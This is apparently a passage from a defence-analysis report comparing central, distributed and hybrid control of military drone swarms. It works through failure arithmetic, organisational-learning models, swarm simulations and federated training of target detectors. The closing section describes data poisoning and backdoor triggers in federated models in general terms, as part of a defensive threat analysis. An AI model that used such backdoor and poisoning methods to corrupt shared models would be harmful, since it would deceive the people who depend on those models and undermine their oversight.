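Suppose a swarm under central control scores 100 points while its links work and 40 when they fail, because drones without orders circle or fly home. Under distributed control, it scores 80 in both conditions. If the links work for a share p of the time, central control averages 100p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 60p. Central control therefore scores higher on average only if the links work more than two thirds of the time.

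The threshold depends on the assumptions. Auctions also need messages, so jamming harms distributed control too. If distributed control dropped to 60 points without links, central control would perform better whenever the links worked more than half the time.

An average over time can also mislead, because the enemy chooses when to jam. If links work 80 per cent of the time, central control is worth 88 on average, which is above 80. But if links work only 40 per cent of the time during attacks, when the force most needs central control, its value during those attacks is 64.

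If switching carried no penalty, a hybrid would score 100 points with links and 80 without, or 80 + 20p on average, and would beat both alternatives whenever the links worked only some of the time. In practice, each drone has to carry the computing power to act alone as well as the radio for central orders, and engineers have to test both modes and the switch between them. The last column of the table includes a five-point deduction for this.

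| Links working | Central | Distributed | Hybrid, free switching | Hybrid, five-point cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 | 80 | 84 | 79 |
| 50% | 70 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| 67% | 80 | 80 | 93 | 88 |
| 80% | 88 | 80 | 96 | 91 |
| 95% | 97 | 80 | 99 | 94 |

With its cost included, the hybrid outperforms distributed control only if the links work more than a quarter of the time, and outperforms central control only if they work less than seven eighths of the time. Its advantage over the better of the two is greatest when the links work two thirds of the time, where central and distributed control perform equally well. A force that doesn't know how badly the enemy will jam its links therefore has good reason to choose a hybrid. It has less reason to do so if it knows the links will nearly always or nearly never work.

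Switching between central and local control also creates faults that neither has alone. Suppose drone A loses contact on its way to target 1. The planner receives no signal, treats A as shot down, and sends drone C. But A has switched to local control and carried on, so both attack target 1. If the planner waits longer before replacing A, it avoids the duplication but leaves the target alone for longer when A really is lost. If the local rules are easier to fool, an enemy can also jam communications just enough to make the swarm switch to them.

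### Fast copying and the loss of variety

The scores so far are fixed, but a fleet can raise them by learning, and how much it learns depends partly on how quickly its units copy one another. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gives the classic account of why faster copying isn't always better. March, who studied organisations at Stanford, called the search for new methods exploration and the refinement of known ones exploitation. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from results tend to shift towards it and stop searching.

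He tested the idea with a simulation in which reality has 30 features, each with a value of 1 or −1, and 50 people start with random beliefs about them. The organisation has its own set of beliefs, called the code, which starts blank. In each period, people adopt beliefs from the code at one rate, and the code changes at another rate to match the people whose beliefs are currently more accurate than its own. In a drone fleet, the code would be the released model and the people would be brigades that keep their own versions of it.

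Everyone ends up with the same beliefs, right or wrong. When people adopt the code quickly, they agree sooner but know less in the end, because the code can learn only from people who differ from it. Knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from people who adopted it slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average learning speed.

The slow learners contributed more than their share of the new knowledge, but the fast learners benefited disproportionately from it. March saw no obvious reason for anyone to choose to learn slowly. A brigade that held back an update and kept experimenting might help the whole fleet, but in the meantime it would still attack inflatable tanks that the updated brigades could recognise as decoys.

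March then let reality change, giving each feature a 2 per cent chance of reversing in each period. Knowledge rose at first, then fell to the level of chance, because everyone had come to agree with the code and nobody was left to correct it. At that rate of change, a fleet that knew everything at the start and never learned again would be right about only 56 per cent of the features after 50 periods, compared with 50 per cent from guessing.

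Staff turnover prevented the collapse. When newcomers with random beliefs replaced a tenth of the people in each period, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but their beliefs differed from the code and were occasionally right where it was wrong. Replacement drones don't offer the same benefit, because they leave the factory with the current release installed. March warned that recruits who already resembled the code would contribute much less exploration.

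In his model, nobody observes reality, so people and the code learn only from each other. A drone fleet, however, gets some fresh evidence from every sortie. If it collects and labels that evidence, its performance needn't fall to chance, even if all its drones are identical. The warning applies most to a fleet that has stopped checking its confident detections.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) removed the central code and let 100 simulated problem-solvers copy one another directly. Each solution consisted of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depended on five others. Problems like this have many dead ends, where no single change helps even though much better solutions exist. In each round, a problem-solver copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better. Otherwise it tried changing one of its own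 choices and kept the change if it helped.

Groups in which everyone could see everyone else did better at first, but they soon settled on the best early solution and had little variety left to improve on it. Groups in slower networks, such as a line in which each member saw only its neighbours, took longer but ended with better solutions. A line is a poor way to deliver a finished update, but it helps the search for a solution because different ideas can develop at either end before one displaces the others.

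The result holds only if the problem is hard, copying is accurate and the run is long. On a simple problem with no dead ends, every network reaches the same answer and the fast one gets there first. Adding a radar signature to a database is close to that case, but working out how a swarm should approach a defended bridge is a harder problem. Even on a hard problem, a slow network that needs 60 days to overtake a fast one never gets ahead if the enemy changes its decoys every 30 days.

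Later work has challenged the result. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search for the best spot on a hidden map, and fast networks did better even on a type of map that should have favoured slow ones. *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) used simulations to offer an explanation. Slow networks did better when members copied their single most successful contact, and fast networks did better when members copied the most common solution. Federated averaging is closer to following the majority than to copying the best unit, so it may be less prone to the problem Lazer and Friedman found. It has the opposite weakness of diluting a rare discovery.

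Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave a complex problem to networks of 16 people and varied how far each person's contacts were also in contact with one another. Tightly clustered groups gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. If that holds for brigades and laboratories, a force should pool its recordings as widely as it can and let several teams work separately on a fix.

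In a second model by March, an erratic method that is occasionally brilliant can beat a steady one when many competitors fight for first place. Against a single competitor, the side with the better average is more likely to win, however much the results vary. War usually has two sides, so the model gives a force no reason to accept erratic drones. Separate teams can still help by trying several fixes at once. If four workshops each have a 40 per cent chance of finding one that works, at least one succeeds 87 per cent of the time, compared with perhaps 60 per cent for one better laboratory. The force then has to recognise the fix that works and give it to everyone. The 87 per cent figure depends on the risky assumption that the workshops fail independently.

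### One flaw in a thousand drones

Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a flaw that will destroy it. If the flaws are independent, like bad solder joints, the force loses about 10 drones on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The chance of losing more than 20 is under 0.2 per cent, so a small reserve covers the loss.

Now suppose that all the drones run the same software, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing the flaw. The force loses every drone if the flaw is present and none otherwise. The average loss is still 10 drones, but the standard deviation is about 100, and spare drones do not help if they run the same software.

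Most real cases lie between these two. If the failures of any two drones have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number that fail is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of drones and p is each one's chance of failure. With 1,000 drones, a correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10.

A force can limit the damage by running different software on each half of the fleet, or by releasing each version in stages. The table compares these methods. For staged release, it assumes that 50 drones get the new version first and that the flaw has an 80 per cent chance of showing up in that group.

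| Arrangement | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flaw in each drone | 10 | 3 | Practically zero |
| One version for all | 10 | 100 | 1% |
| Two versions, independent flaws | 10 | 70 | 0.01% |
| Two versions; if one has the flaw, a 30% chance that the other does too | 10 | 80 | 0.3% |
| One version, staged release | 2.4 | 45 | 0.2% |

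Two independent versions make total loss a hundred times less likely, but they nearly double the chance of a mass failure, because either version can fail and disable 500 drones. The better choice depends on how many drones the force needs. If it can hold its front with 400, using two versions cuts its chance of falling short from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but if it needs 600, the chance rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

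Unlike a second version, staged release also lowers the average loss. But it delays the update for most of the fleet, and the 80 per cent figure is on the high side for a flaw that appears only when the enemy triggers it.

The figure of 0.01 per cent holds only if the two versions fail independently. Engineers of safety-critical software once hoped that separate teams would provide this independence. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, and the versions run side by side and vote on each answer. If each of three versions fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority vote is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time.

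*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version ran on the same million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable, according to *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 test cases, and eight failed together in two cases. That was far more than chance would produce, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. They limited their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", as quoted on the engineer Jack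 Ganssle's blog.

Versions of a program written by teams that have never met can still tend to fail together, because some situations are hard for all of them. Suppose that a tenth of all situations are hard, and that every version fails in 10 per cent of those and never in the easy ones. Each version then fails 1 per cent of the time. Two versions fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all situations, or 0.1 per cent, which is ten times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

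Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misstating what it had done. A second version still helps. In the table, even the pair with a 30 per cent overlap is less than a third as likely to lose the whole fleet as a single version. But a force can't trust an estimate of that risk made by multiplying the two versions' small failure probabilities together.

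It can't easily measure the overlap either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA study, Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. A drone fleet can tolerate lower reliability, but engineers would still need about 30,000 test cases without a joint failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that two versions fail together less than once in 10,000 cases.

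Two recognition models may share even more faults than two hand-written programs. If different companies train them on the same pictures, and none of the pictures shows the new inflatable tank, both models may well mistake it for a real one. Separate training data or a different sensor would probably do more to prevent shared faults than a second team of programmers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions so much cheaper that people are experimenting with the method again. However, several versions written by one language model could easily share its mistakes.

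The calculations also treat the flaw as a chance event, but an enemy will look for it. An enemy who captures one drone can study the software of every drone that runs the same version, and a weakness found there works against all of them. If half the fleet runs a second version, the weakness works against only half the drones, and the enemy has to search again to defeat the rest.

Scharre (2016) makes a wider argument about this kind of failure in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A soldier who misjudges a target makes one mistake, and the soldier next to him may judge better. But an autonomous weapon can repeat its mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type may be making it at the same time. In passages quoted by Gizmodo, Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side because of hacking, enemy manipulation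 or unexpected interactions.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, judged that the problems people commonly fear from autonomy pose a low risk of civilian casualties and fratricide, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that has other checks. This argument is good where people approve each target, but weaker for a swarm that has lost its communication links. Checking each strike also would not prevent a shared flaw from grounding the fleet.

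A better reply to Scharre is that a shared model spreads fixes as widely as flaws. The fleet that meets the new dummy four times a day needs 50 recordings to retrain its model. If it loses a drone at each meeting and all its drones share one model, it loses 50 drones in 12.5 days, after which every drone can have the correction. If the same fleet were split into ten groups that had separate models and shared nothing, each group would need its own 50 recordings. Collecting them would take 125 days, and the fleet would lose 500 drones. The uniform fleet is therefore much better off against a fault that does its damage slowly and visibly.

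The reply fails when the damage comes faster than the fix. If a hidden trigger disables every drone in the air within a minute, a fix three hours later helps only the drones still in their crates. The fix also has to travel by the same route as the flaw, so an intruder who controls the office that releases updates can withhold it. And if the flaw is in the code that checks updates, the drones may reject the fix, and technicians will then have to repair each one by cable.

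## Experiments comparing central and distributed control

Several research teams have compared central and distributed control on the same task, mostly with simulated robots. The robots' software stayed the same throughout each run, so these experiments show how well each arrangement controls robots, but not how quickly a fleet learns.

### Twelve drones and ten servers

*To Centralize or Not To Centralize* (Hu, Bruno and colleagues, 2018) describes an early comparison at Cornell University using 12 small quadcopters, a wireless router and a cluster of ten servers. The drones had to follow routes, avoid obstacles and recognise people, buildings, trees and other drones.

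Under central control, a program on one server took the tasks in order. For each task, it ruled out the drones without the right sensors, estimated how much battery power each remaining drone would use, including the flight to the task's location, and chose the drone that would use the least. Under distributed control, each idle drone went through the same list and took the first task that its sensors and battery allowed. If two drones picked the same task, the first to claim it kept it and the other tried again. A drone at the south end of a field could therefore take a task at the north end while another idle drone hovered beside that task's location.

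With 12 drones, both methods assigned tasks about equally fast, but the drones finished sooner under central control because it matched them to tasks better. For larger swarms the team used a simulator, which came within 2 per cent of the real drones' assignment delays and within 5 per cent of their task times. With 1,000 simulated drones, central control still made better assignments but took much longer to make them, while the delay under distributed control hardly changed. In swarms of 10,000 or more, most tasks had delays that were long for the experiment, though still less than a second. Such a delay hardly matters to a drone that needs five minutes to reach its target, but it is too long for avoiding an obstacle.

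The team then made the drones unequal in sensors, battery charge and processor speed, and cut a tenth of them off the network every few seconds. Under distributed control, completed tasks took 56 per cent longer on average than under central control, and 18 per cent of tasks were never finished. The central program detected when a drone dropped out and gave its task to another, but in the distributed version no drone did this.

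This result is surprising because resilience is the usual argument for distributed control, but it depends heavily on the design of the experiment. The drones didn't communicate with each other, so none could take over a neighbour's task. The team also cut off individual drones but never the controller. In practice, a jammer can cut off every drone in an area at once, and a missile can destroy the server. Even the distributed drones took their tasks from a list on the servers, so neither version could have worked without the servers.

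Hu and colleagues also looked for ways to speed up central control. About a third of the delay came from exchanging messages with the drones, and the rest from checking the state of the swarm and assigning tasks. When they simulated faster networking and several schedulers working in parallel, the delay fell enough that they thought central control could work in large swarms. The limit on swarm size is therefore the part of this 2018 result most likely to be out of date.

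### Five ways to sweep an area

Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024), in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, tested several arrangements between fully central and fully distributed control. In each of 2,000 simulated trials, small ground robots had to visit all 256 squares of an arena four metres wide and spend the same amount of time in each. Scouts searching a sector for inflatable tanks have a similar job.

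In the most distributed arrangement, the robots drove straight ahead until they met something and then turned away. In the next, hovering drones acted as beacons and sent robots away whenever one beacon had more than a quarter of the group in view. In the hybrid arrangement, three drones that each saw only part of the arena organised themselves into a small hierarchy and led the robots across it in a line. In the central formation, one drone that saw the whole arena led the same line. In the last arrangement, a planner divided the arena into lanes beforehand, and one drone kept each robot in its lane.

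The table gives the averages for eight robots. The last column shows how unevenly the robots divided their time among the squares, where zero is ideal.

| Control | Squares visited | Time steps | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 92.3% | 7,702 | 11.87 |
| Beacons | 91.5% | 7,817 | 12.26 |
| Hybrid formation | 99.9% | 4,101 | 6.55 |
| Central formation | 100% | 4,101 | 6.13 |
| Lanes planned beforehand | 99.99% | 3,633 | 3.54 |

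The hybrid did almost as well as the central formation, although none of its drones could see the whole arena. Robots using the beacons did no better than robots driving at random, probably because the beacons only marked places to avoid.

To test resilience, the team stopped two, four or six of the eight robots at step 400, roughly a tenth of the way through a central sweep. With four robots stopped, the two distributed arrangements ended with about 80 per cent of the squares visited, compared with about 60 per cent for the other three. The lower figure is close to the 55 per cent expected if all the robots do the first tenth of the work, half of them do the rest, and nobody takes over the lanes of the stopped robots. Robots without lanes can cover more because they wander into the gaps.

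But wandering took up to three times as long. In the same amount of time, the central and planned arrangements covered at least as much ground as the distributed ones, until six robots had failed and all five arrangements performed alike. The hybrid sometimes covered slightly less. Central control therefore suits scouts with 20 minutes of battery, even after losses, while robots that can search all day may find more if they wander.

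Jamshidpey and colleagues didn't let the central arrangements replan after a failure, and they expect replanning would help substantially. Four surviving robots with new lanes would need about twice as long but could cover the whole arena. The team also never disabled a supervising drone, though every arrangement except the random walk depends on one. The hybrid would probably survive such a loss best, because its ground robots fall back on the random walk when they lose contact, and in other tasks the same kind of hierarchy has kept working after its leader failed.

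### Drones that fail without a signal

In the Cornell experiment, distributed control did badly because no drone noticed when another dropped out. Newer simulations suggest that better rules can largely fix this problem. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) compares seven distributed controllers with an idealised central planner. The drones take off from a launch pad and must fill positions that form a picture, while some of them fail without any signal. Every controller succeeded in all its runs at the two easier difficulty levels. The table shows the results for the hardest level, with 120 runs for each controller.

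| Controller | Success | Median time to fill 95% of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Basic auction | 5% | 204 |
| Random choice of position | 62% | 684 |
| Ant-like markers, settings chosen by hand | 72% | 631 |
| Nearest free position | 89% | 583 |
| Auction with reset | 89% | 422 |
| Ant-like markers, tuned settings | 98% | 190 |
| Auction with reset, tuned settings | 99% | 183 |
| Idealised central planner | 100% | 100 |

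The basic auction resembles the bundle auction of Choi and colleagues. If a drone wins a position and then fails silently, its bid stays on its neighbours' lists of highest bids, so no other drone tries to replace it. That probably explains why the basic auction managed only 5 per cent, and why a reset raised the figure to 89 per cent. Its median time is presumably short because it reflects only the few runs that succeeded.

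Success depended far more on the choice of distributed method than on the choice between the best distributed method and the central planner. The planner was still almost twice as fast, but it was an ideal that no real headquarters can match under jamming. With 300 drones, the best of five sets of settings also raised the tuned auction with reset from 16 successes in 24 runs to 24. A force can change settings with an update, so a swarm that performs badly in its first month may not need a new architecture.

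Other simulations produced similar results. On an undated project page, Collektive reports that robots reassigning tasks among themselves after failures performed almost as well as an ideal central planner when their radios had enough range. When many robots failed, the most robust method was gossip, in which robots pass information between neighbours without a leader.

*On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (2025) compares three central planners with four distributed ones at spreading robots out to observe an unknown space. The central planners reliably found solutions, but three of the four distributed methods often failed. Two of those three had learned their behaviour through training, and the paper describes such policies as vulnerable to broken links and poor at handling unfamiliar surroundings. The fourth distributed method, which was carefully designed,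 was competitive with the best central planners and sometimes needed fewer robots.

Distributed control does not guarantee resilience, even when no message has to cross a radio link. *Learning to crawl* (2025) simulated a soft crawler with many suckers and found that performance dropped more slowly under central control as suckers failed. After a failure at the head, performance dropped by 60 per cent with fully distributed control and by less than 20 per cent with the most robust central design. A central controller responds to the state of the whole body, so one faulty sucker affects it less. However, the crawler is a single body, and the simulation did not include jamming of its internal signals.

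Partial failures can be worse than complete ones. A drone with a faulty compass, for example, may lead others off course, whereas a crashed drone leaves a gap. The swarm researchers Jan Bjerknes and Alan Winfield showed that a half-working robot can hold back its neighbours, so a swarm can become less reliable as it grows.

### Why the largest fleets follow a central plan

Vásárhelyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) draws on the most experience with both methods. He is a physicist at Eötvös University in Budapest whose team flew 50 to 100 real quadcopters under distributed control and simulated up to 5,000. He writes that the team "blindly believed" distributed control was the only future for drone swarms. In 2015 it founded a company to sell the technology, but the large market it hoped for never arrived. The company moved into drone shows and now develops software that controls them centrally. His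 argument goes against decades of his own research, although it also fits his current business.

One of his main reasons is cost. A drone that follows orders needs less computing power and fewer sensors than one that makes its own decisions, and the saving grows with the size of the fleet. A distributed drone also has to recover on its own when something goes wrong. Operators who fly by hand often underestimate how hard that is, because they correct a wrong altitude or a drift towards an obstacle without thinking.

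He also values predictability. A central plan produces the same flight each time, which makes it easier to test, to certify and to investigate after an accident. In a distributed swarm, the operator decides what the drones should do but not how, and small local interactions can add up to behaviour that nobody planned. For the same reason, he writes that enlarging a distributed swarm is among the hardest problems in practice, contrary to the common claim that it is easy.

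Vásárhelyi's evidence for central control comes mainly from drone shows, in which several thousand drones can fly together. Light shows are entirely pre-programmed, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, an article from the London defence think tank RUSI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doesn't count them as swarms. But Vásárhelyi's definition of central control includes plans made before take-off. A successful show proves that a computer can plan thousands of routes that don't collide, but not that it can collect reports from thousands of drones in flight and keep changing their orders.

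Drone shows also take place in unusually favourable conditions. The organisers choose the site, and the drones stay within range of stable communication links and navigate to within centimetres. An enemy would jam both the links and the satellite signals used for navigation. In the earlier link-quality calculation, central control had the higher average only when links worked more than two thirds of the time, and at a show they work almost always. Losses also matter less at a show, where a failed drone leaves a dark spot in the picture. If a strike drone fails on the way, its target may be left standing unless somebody reassigns the task.

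The cost argument applies much better to war, because a strike drone flies only once. If onboard computing and sensors raised the price of a drone from $1,000 to $1,300, $1 million would buy 769 drones instead of 1,000, and each would have to achieve 30 per cent more to compensate. The more expensive drones might manage this under heavy jamming, because a cheaper drone that depends on a link achieves nothing when that link is jammed.

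Predictability has mixed value in war. An enemy who has watched ten identical attacks can prepare for the eleventh. But a force that updates its software every week has to test every version, which is easier if the same inputs always produce the same flight. In a distributed swarm, a small change to the rule for keeping distance might work well with five drones and cause collisions with fifty. Civil aviation certification matters less at the front, although a commander still has to know how the drones he sends out will behave.

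Vásárhelyi recommends a hybrid. He would give drones local control only where it clearly helps, such as in avoiding collisions at the last minute or adapting to each other during a shared task, and keep the rest central. RUSI suggests a modest military version, in which one operator launches a salvo of drones that can change route or return by themselves when they meet electronic warfare. It considers this technically fairly easy.

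*Facultative Swarming* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding when to switch, which each drone or area applies separately. The cost of central control in an area is

J = E + w·S

where E is the normal running cost, S lists the local stresses, such as threats, disruption and scarce resources, and w gives each stress a weight. When central control becomes too costly in one area, the drones there go local while the rest of the fleet stays under central control. To prevent constant switching, the rule demands a clear margin before each change and a minimum time in each mode.

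Switching back to central control is harder, because headquarters can't send the order over a link that doesn't work. The drones need a sign of recovery that they can measure themselves, and they have to agree on it with their neighbours. If an enemy works out the weights and uses them to trigger the switch, the force also has to send out new weights.

### Military flights and a game of clues

Military experiments have used more real aircraft but provide less evidence about whether central or distributed control is better. In 2015, a team at the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 fixed-wing drones under a single operator. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aimed for autonomous swarms of 250 or more drones, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Drone Swarms*. At the programme's last field exercise, one commander supervised about 100 robots in the air and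 on the ground. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues estimated that his workload often exceeded their threshold for overload, although he completed his missions.

These flights show that one person can run a large group if the robots handle the details. They don't show that distributed control is better than central control, because nobody flew the same missions under both. The commander's workload suggests that a person, rather than a server, can limit central control.

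The US Defense Department sponsored ELICIT, a computer game for studying human teams. Each player receives a few clues about a planned attack, and the team must work out who will attack what, where and when. Researchers control who may contact whom, so they can give the same puzzle to a hierarchy or to a fully connected team. Shore and colleagues used a version of the game for their experiment on clustered networks. That experiment is more relevant to analysts and workshops turning recordings into fixes than to drones in flight.

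### The figures of 30 and 5 per cent

A literature review that appeared as a preprint in August 2026 claims that distributed swarms stay effective after losing up to 30 per cent of their drones, while centrally controlled swarms tolerate losses of only 5 per cent. The two figures don't come from the same experiment, so the sixfold difference doesn't settle the argument between central and distributed control.

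The 30 per cent comes from two sets of tests on distributed control. In one, researchers simulated 50 robots, stopped 30 per cent of them at step 400 and found that the others still coordinated well. In the other, researchers tested trained controllers with 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the units failing. In both cases, the researchers chose 30 per cent as a level of loss to test and did not find it to be the point beyond which swarms break down. The review doesn't mention any central controller that went through the same tests.

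The review cites a 2025 article on drone swarms in the trade publication EE Times for the 5 per cent figure and describes no measurement. *Drone swarms* (Spinko, 2025), an article with almost the same title in The Robot Report, gives no figure for losses, though the two texts may differ. The review's explanation is that a pre-programmed swarm can't reorganise itself when drones fail. That is true of a light show, but a central controller that receives reports in flight can reassign tasks, as the one at Cornell did. The body of the review says that a 5 per cent loss "can cause" a mission to fail, but the abstract states this as a general limit.

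Central control kept working in two experiments where fleets lost robots or contact with them. When Hu and colleagues disconnected 10 per cent of their drones at a time, central control completed more tasks than distributed control. In tests by Jamshidpey and colleagues, the central arrangements still covered about 60 per cent of the arena after losing half their robots, without any replanning.

If one drone in a centrally controlled swarm of 20 carries the planner and no other drone can take over, losing that one drone may end the mission, even though it is only 5 per cent of the fleet. Losing any other drone reduces the swarm's strength by about 5 per cent. A fair test would therefore compare a distributed swarm with a centrally controlled one that can replan, and would destroy ordinary drones in some runs and the planner in others.

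## Experiments on shared learning and on corrupted updates

In the control experiments, the robots' software never changed. Other researchers have let the models change, usually through federated learning, and measured their accuracy. Some studied what units gain by sharing what they learn, and others studied what happens when an enemy corrupts the shared updates. Nearly all of this work took place in simulation or on computers on the ground, so it shows little about how well a fleet would learn as its drones lose contact and get shot down.

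### Four nodes and seven kinds of target

The Sherpa.ai team, whose trial with slow connections was described earlier, also ran the test closest to the military problem. In *Federated Learning for Object Detection*, the team trained compact detectors on drone photographs of artillery, missiles, radars, rocket launchers, soldiers, tanks and other vehicles. It divided the training pictures unevenly among four nodes, each representing a drone, so that one might hold many pictures of tanks and few of radars. It then compared three arrangements. In the first, each node trained a model on only its own pictures. In the second, one central computer trained on all the pictures. In the third, each node made ten passes through its own pictures, a server averaged the nodes' model weights, and the cycle ran ten times.

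The team scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. A detection counts as correct if it gives the right class and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The score combines the fraction of detections that are correct with the fraction of real objects that the model finds, across all levels of confidence. The table gives averages over ten runs for the most accurate of four detectors. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the fraction of the gap between single-drone and central training that federated learning closed.

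| | Single drone | Central | Federated | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 0.467 | 0.732 | 0.714 | 93% |
| All classes, stricter test of box position | 0.280 | 0.496 | 0.470 | 88% |
| Tanks | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 103% |
| Rocket launchers | 0.526 | 0.840 | 0.768 | 77% |
| Radars | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.603 | 76% |

Sharing raised the single drone's score by more than half, and keeping the pictures on the drones lowered the score by only about 0.02 compared with central training. With the other three detectors, federated learning closed between 91 and 98 per cent of the gap between a single drone and central training. Federated learning did worst on radars and rocket launchers. Averaging may have diluted what one or two nodes had learned about them, although the team did not test that explanation. The federated model's small lead on tanks is well within the variation between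 runs.

However, the single-drone score is a low baseline, because each node had on average about a quarter of the pictures. Every arrangement made 100 passes in total, so a node training alone also adjusted its weights about a quarter as often as the central computer did. A real drone would probably start with a model trained on far more pictures, so sharing would improve its recognition of familiar targets by less.

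Limiting connections to 600 kbit/s lengthened training but left accuracy about the same, as expected, because a slow link delays the weights without changing them. Central training took 4 hours 30 minutes and federated training at full speed took 2 hours, but this comparison favours federated learning because four nodes divided the work that one computer did alone in central training.

All four nodes were honest, and no attacker took part. The pictures had correct labels from the start, and all seven classes were present. The test therefore shows that nodes can pool what they have learned about familiar targets, but not how soon a fleet would learn to recognise a new inflatable tank. None of the nodes flew, but the paper cites an earlier study by Lu and Sun in which a detector trained by federated learning ran fast enough on a real drone to be practical.

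### From the forest to the city

A single averaged model has to suit every environment where the fleet works. Mahmood, Shakeel and colleagues (2026) simulated an alternative in *Domain-Aware Hierarchical Federated Learning for UAV Swarms Across Heterogeneous Environments*, using 40 drones over a city, a village, a forest and a lake. The drones had to distinguish between people, vehicles, buildings, vegetation and water, and 12 of them moved to a different zone during the mission.

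The learning is hierarchical, with the drones divided into four clusters. The leader of each cluster combines its members' changes before sending them to a central server. The model has a shared part, which all the drones train, and a separate final part for each environment. A drone compares its latest sensor readings with the typical pattern for each zone and uses the final part that fits best, or a blend of two if the match is unclear. When the server merges the final parts, it gives more influence over each weight to the drones whose predictions depend on that weight most, rather than simply counting examples. This could help with the dilution problem, because a drone that has learned something unusual would keep more of its influence on the weights that matter.

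The table shows accuracy at the end of a run in which drones moved from the forest to the city.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One averaged model for all drones | 82% |
| One model, with changes added as they arrive | 87% |
| Fixed groups based on the starting zone | 90% |
| Clusters based on battery, links and computing power | 93% |
| The same, with the server updating when events require it | 95% |
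| Clusters and final parts matched to the environment | about 97% |

Most of the improvement over the single averaged model came with the ordinary clusters, before the researchers added anything about the environment. In a separate test, adding the new components to the ordinary clusters one at a time raised accuracy in small steps from 93.2 to 96.8 per cent. The separate final parts accounted for 0.8 points of the increase.

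The simulation included no attacker, and its drones had no cameras. Each object was a list of 24 numbers. Mahmood and colleagues shifted these numbers by a fixed amount for each zone and added random noise. Real cities and forests differ less neatly. The drones also had a map of the zones, which a force would have to draw up itself. The scheme as described searches all the ways of dividing the drones into clusters. For 40 drones and four clusters there could be about 10²⁴ of these, far too many to check in the reported 0.18 seconds, so the simulation presumably took a shortcut.

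The design deals with a problem described earlier in the report, in which an update helped drones over forest but harmed those over steppe. Each drone carries every version of the final part and switches between them as it moves. The force still has to test each version, and a drone that misjudges its surroundings will use the wrong one.

### Small computers and a smaller model

Alruwaili and Tunc (2026), in *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation*, used real hardware in a bench test. Five Raspberry Pi 4 boards, cheap single-board computers, stood in for drones, and a laptop was the server. To detect intruders, their model sorted recorded network traffic from small commercial drones into normal activity and three kinds of attack.

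To save bandwidth, they used knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The server trained a large "teacher" on a fifth of the recordings. Each board then trained a smaller "student" on its own share of the rest and sent its weights to the server. The server averaged these weights and adjusted the resulting student to imitate the teacher's graded answers. A graded answer might rate a message as 70 per cent likely to be one kind of attack and 30 per cent likely to be another, which gives the student more information than a label alone.

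The smaller model cut the data that each board sent over ten rounds from about 700 kilobytes to 250, and average processor use from 17 to 12 per cent. Accuracy rose from about 97 to 98.6 per cent. At 600 kbit/s, sending and receiving the smaller model's weights for all ten rounds would take less than seven seconds, compared with 71 minutes for the Sherpa.ai detector. Updates to a network-traffic model can therefore be shared much faster than updates to an image detector.

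The experiment is weaker evidence that sharing improves accuracy, because no board trained alone for comparison. The teacher had already reached about 98 per cent on recordings held back from its training, so central training on a fifth of the data did nearly as well as the whole federation. The boards' data were also fairly similar. Nobody attacked the learning itself, and the attacks in the recordings were only examples for the model to recognise.

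### What an attacker can corrupt

Federated learning lets every participant influence the model that all the others use. An enemy who controls one participant gains that influence and can use it in several ways.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by labelling real tanks as dummies. The attacker may want to lower accuracy in general, which researchers often simulate by swapping labels at random, or to worsen the recognition of one class. An ordinary accuracy test will show either kind of damage if the test pictures are clean and include enough of the affected class.

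A backdoor changes how a model classifies pictures containing a trigger, such as a certain mark on a vehicle, but leaves the model accurate on ordinary pictures. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of pictures containing the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker intends.

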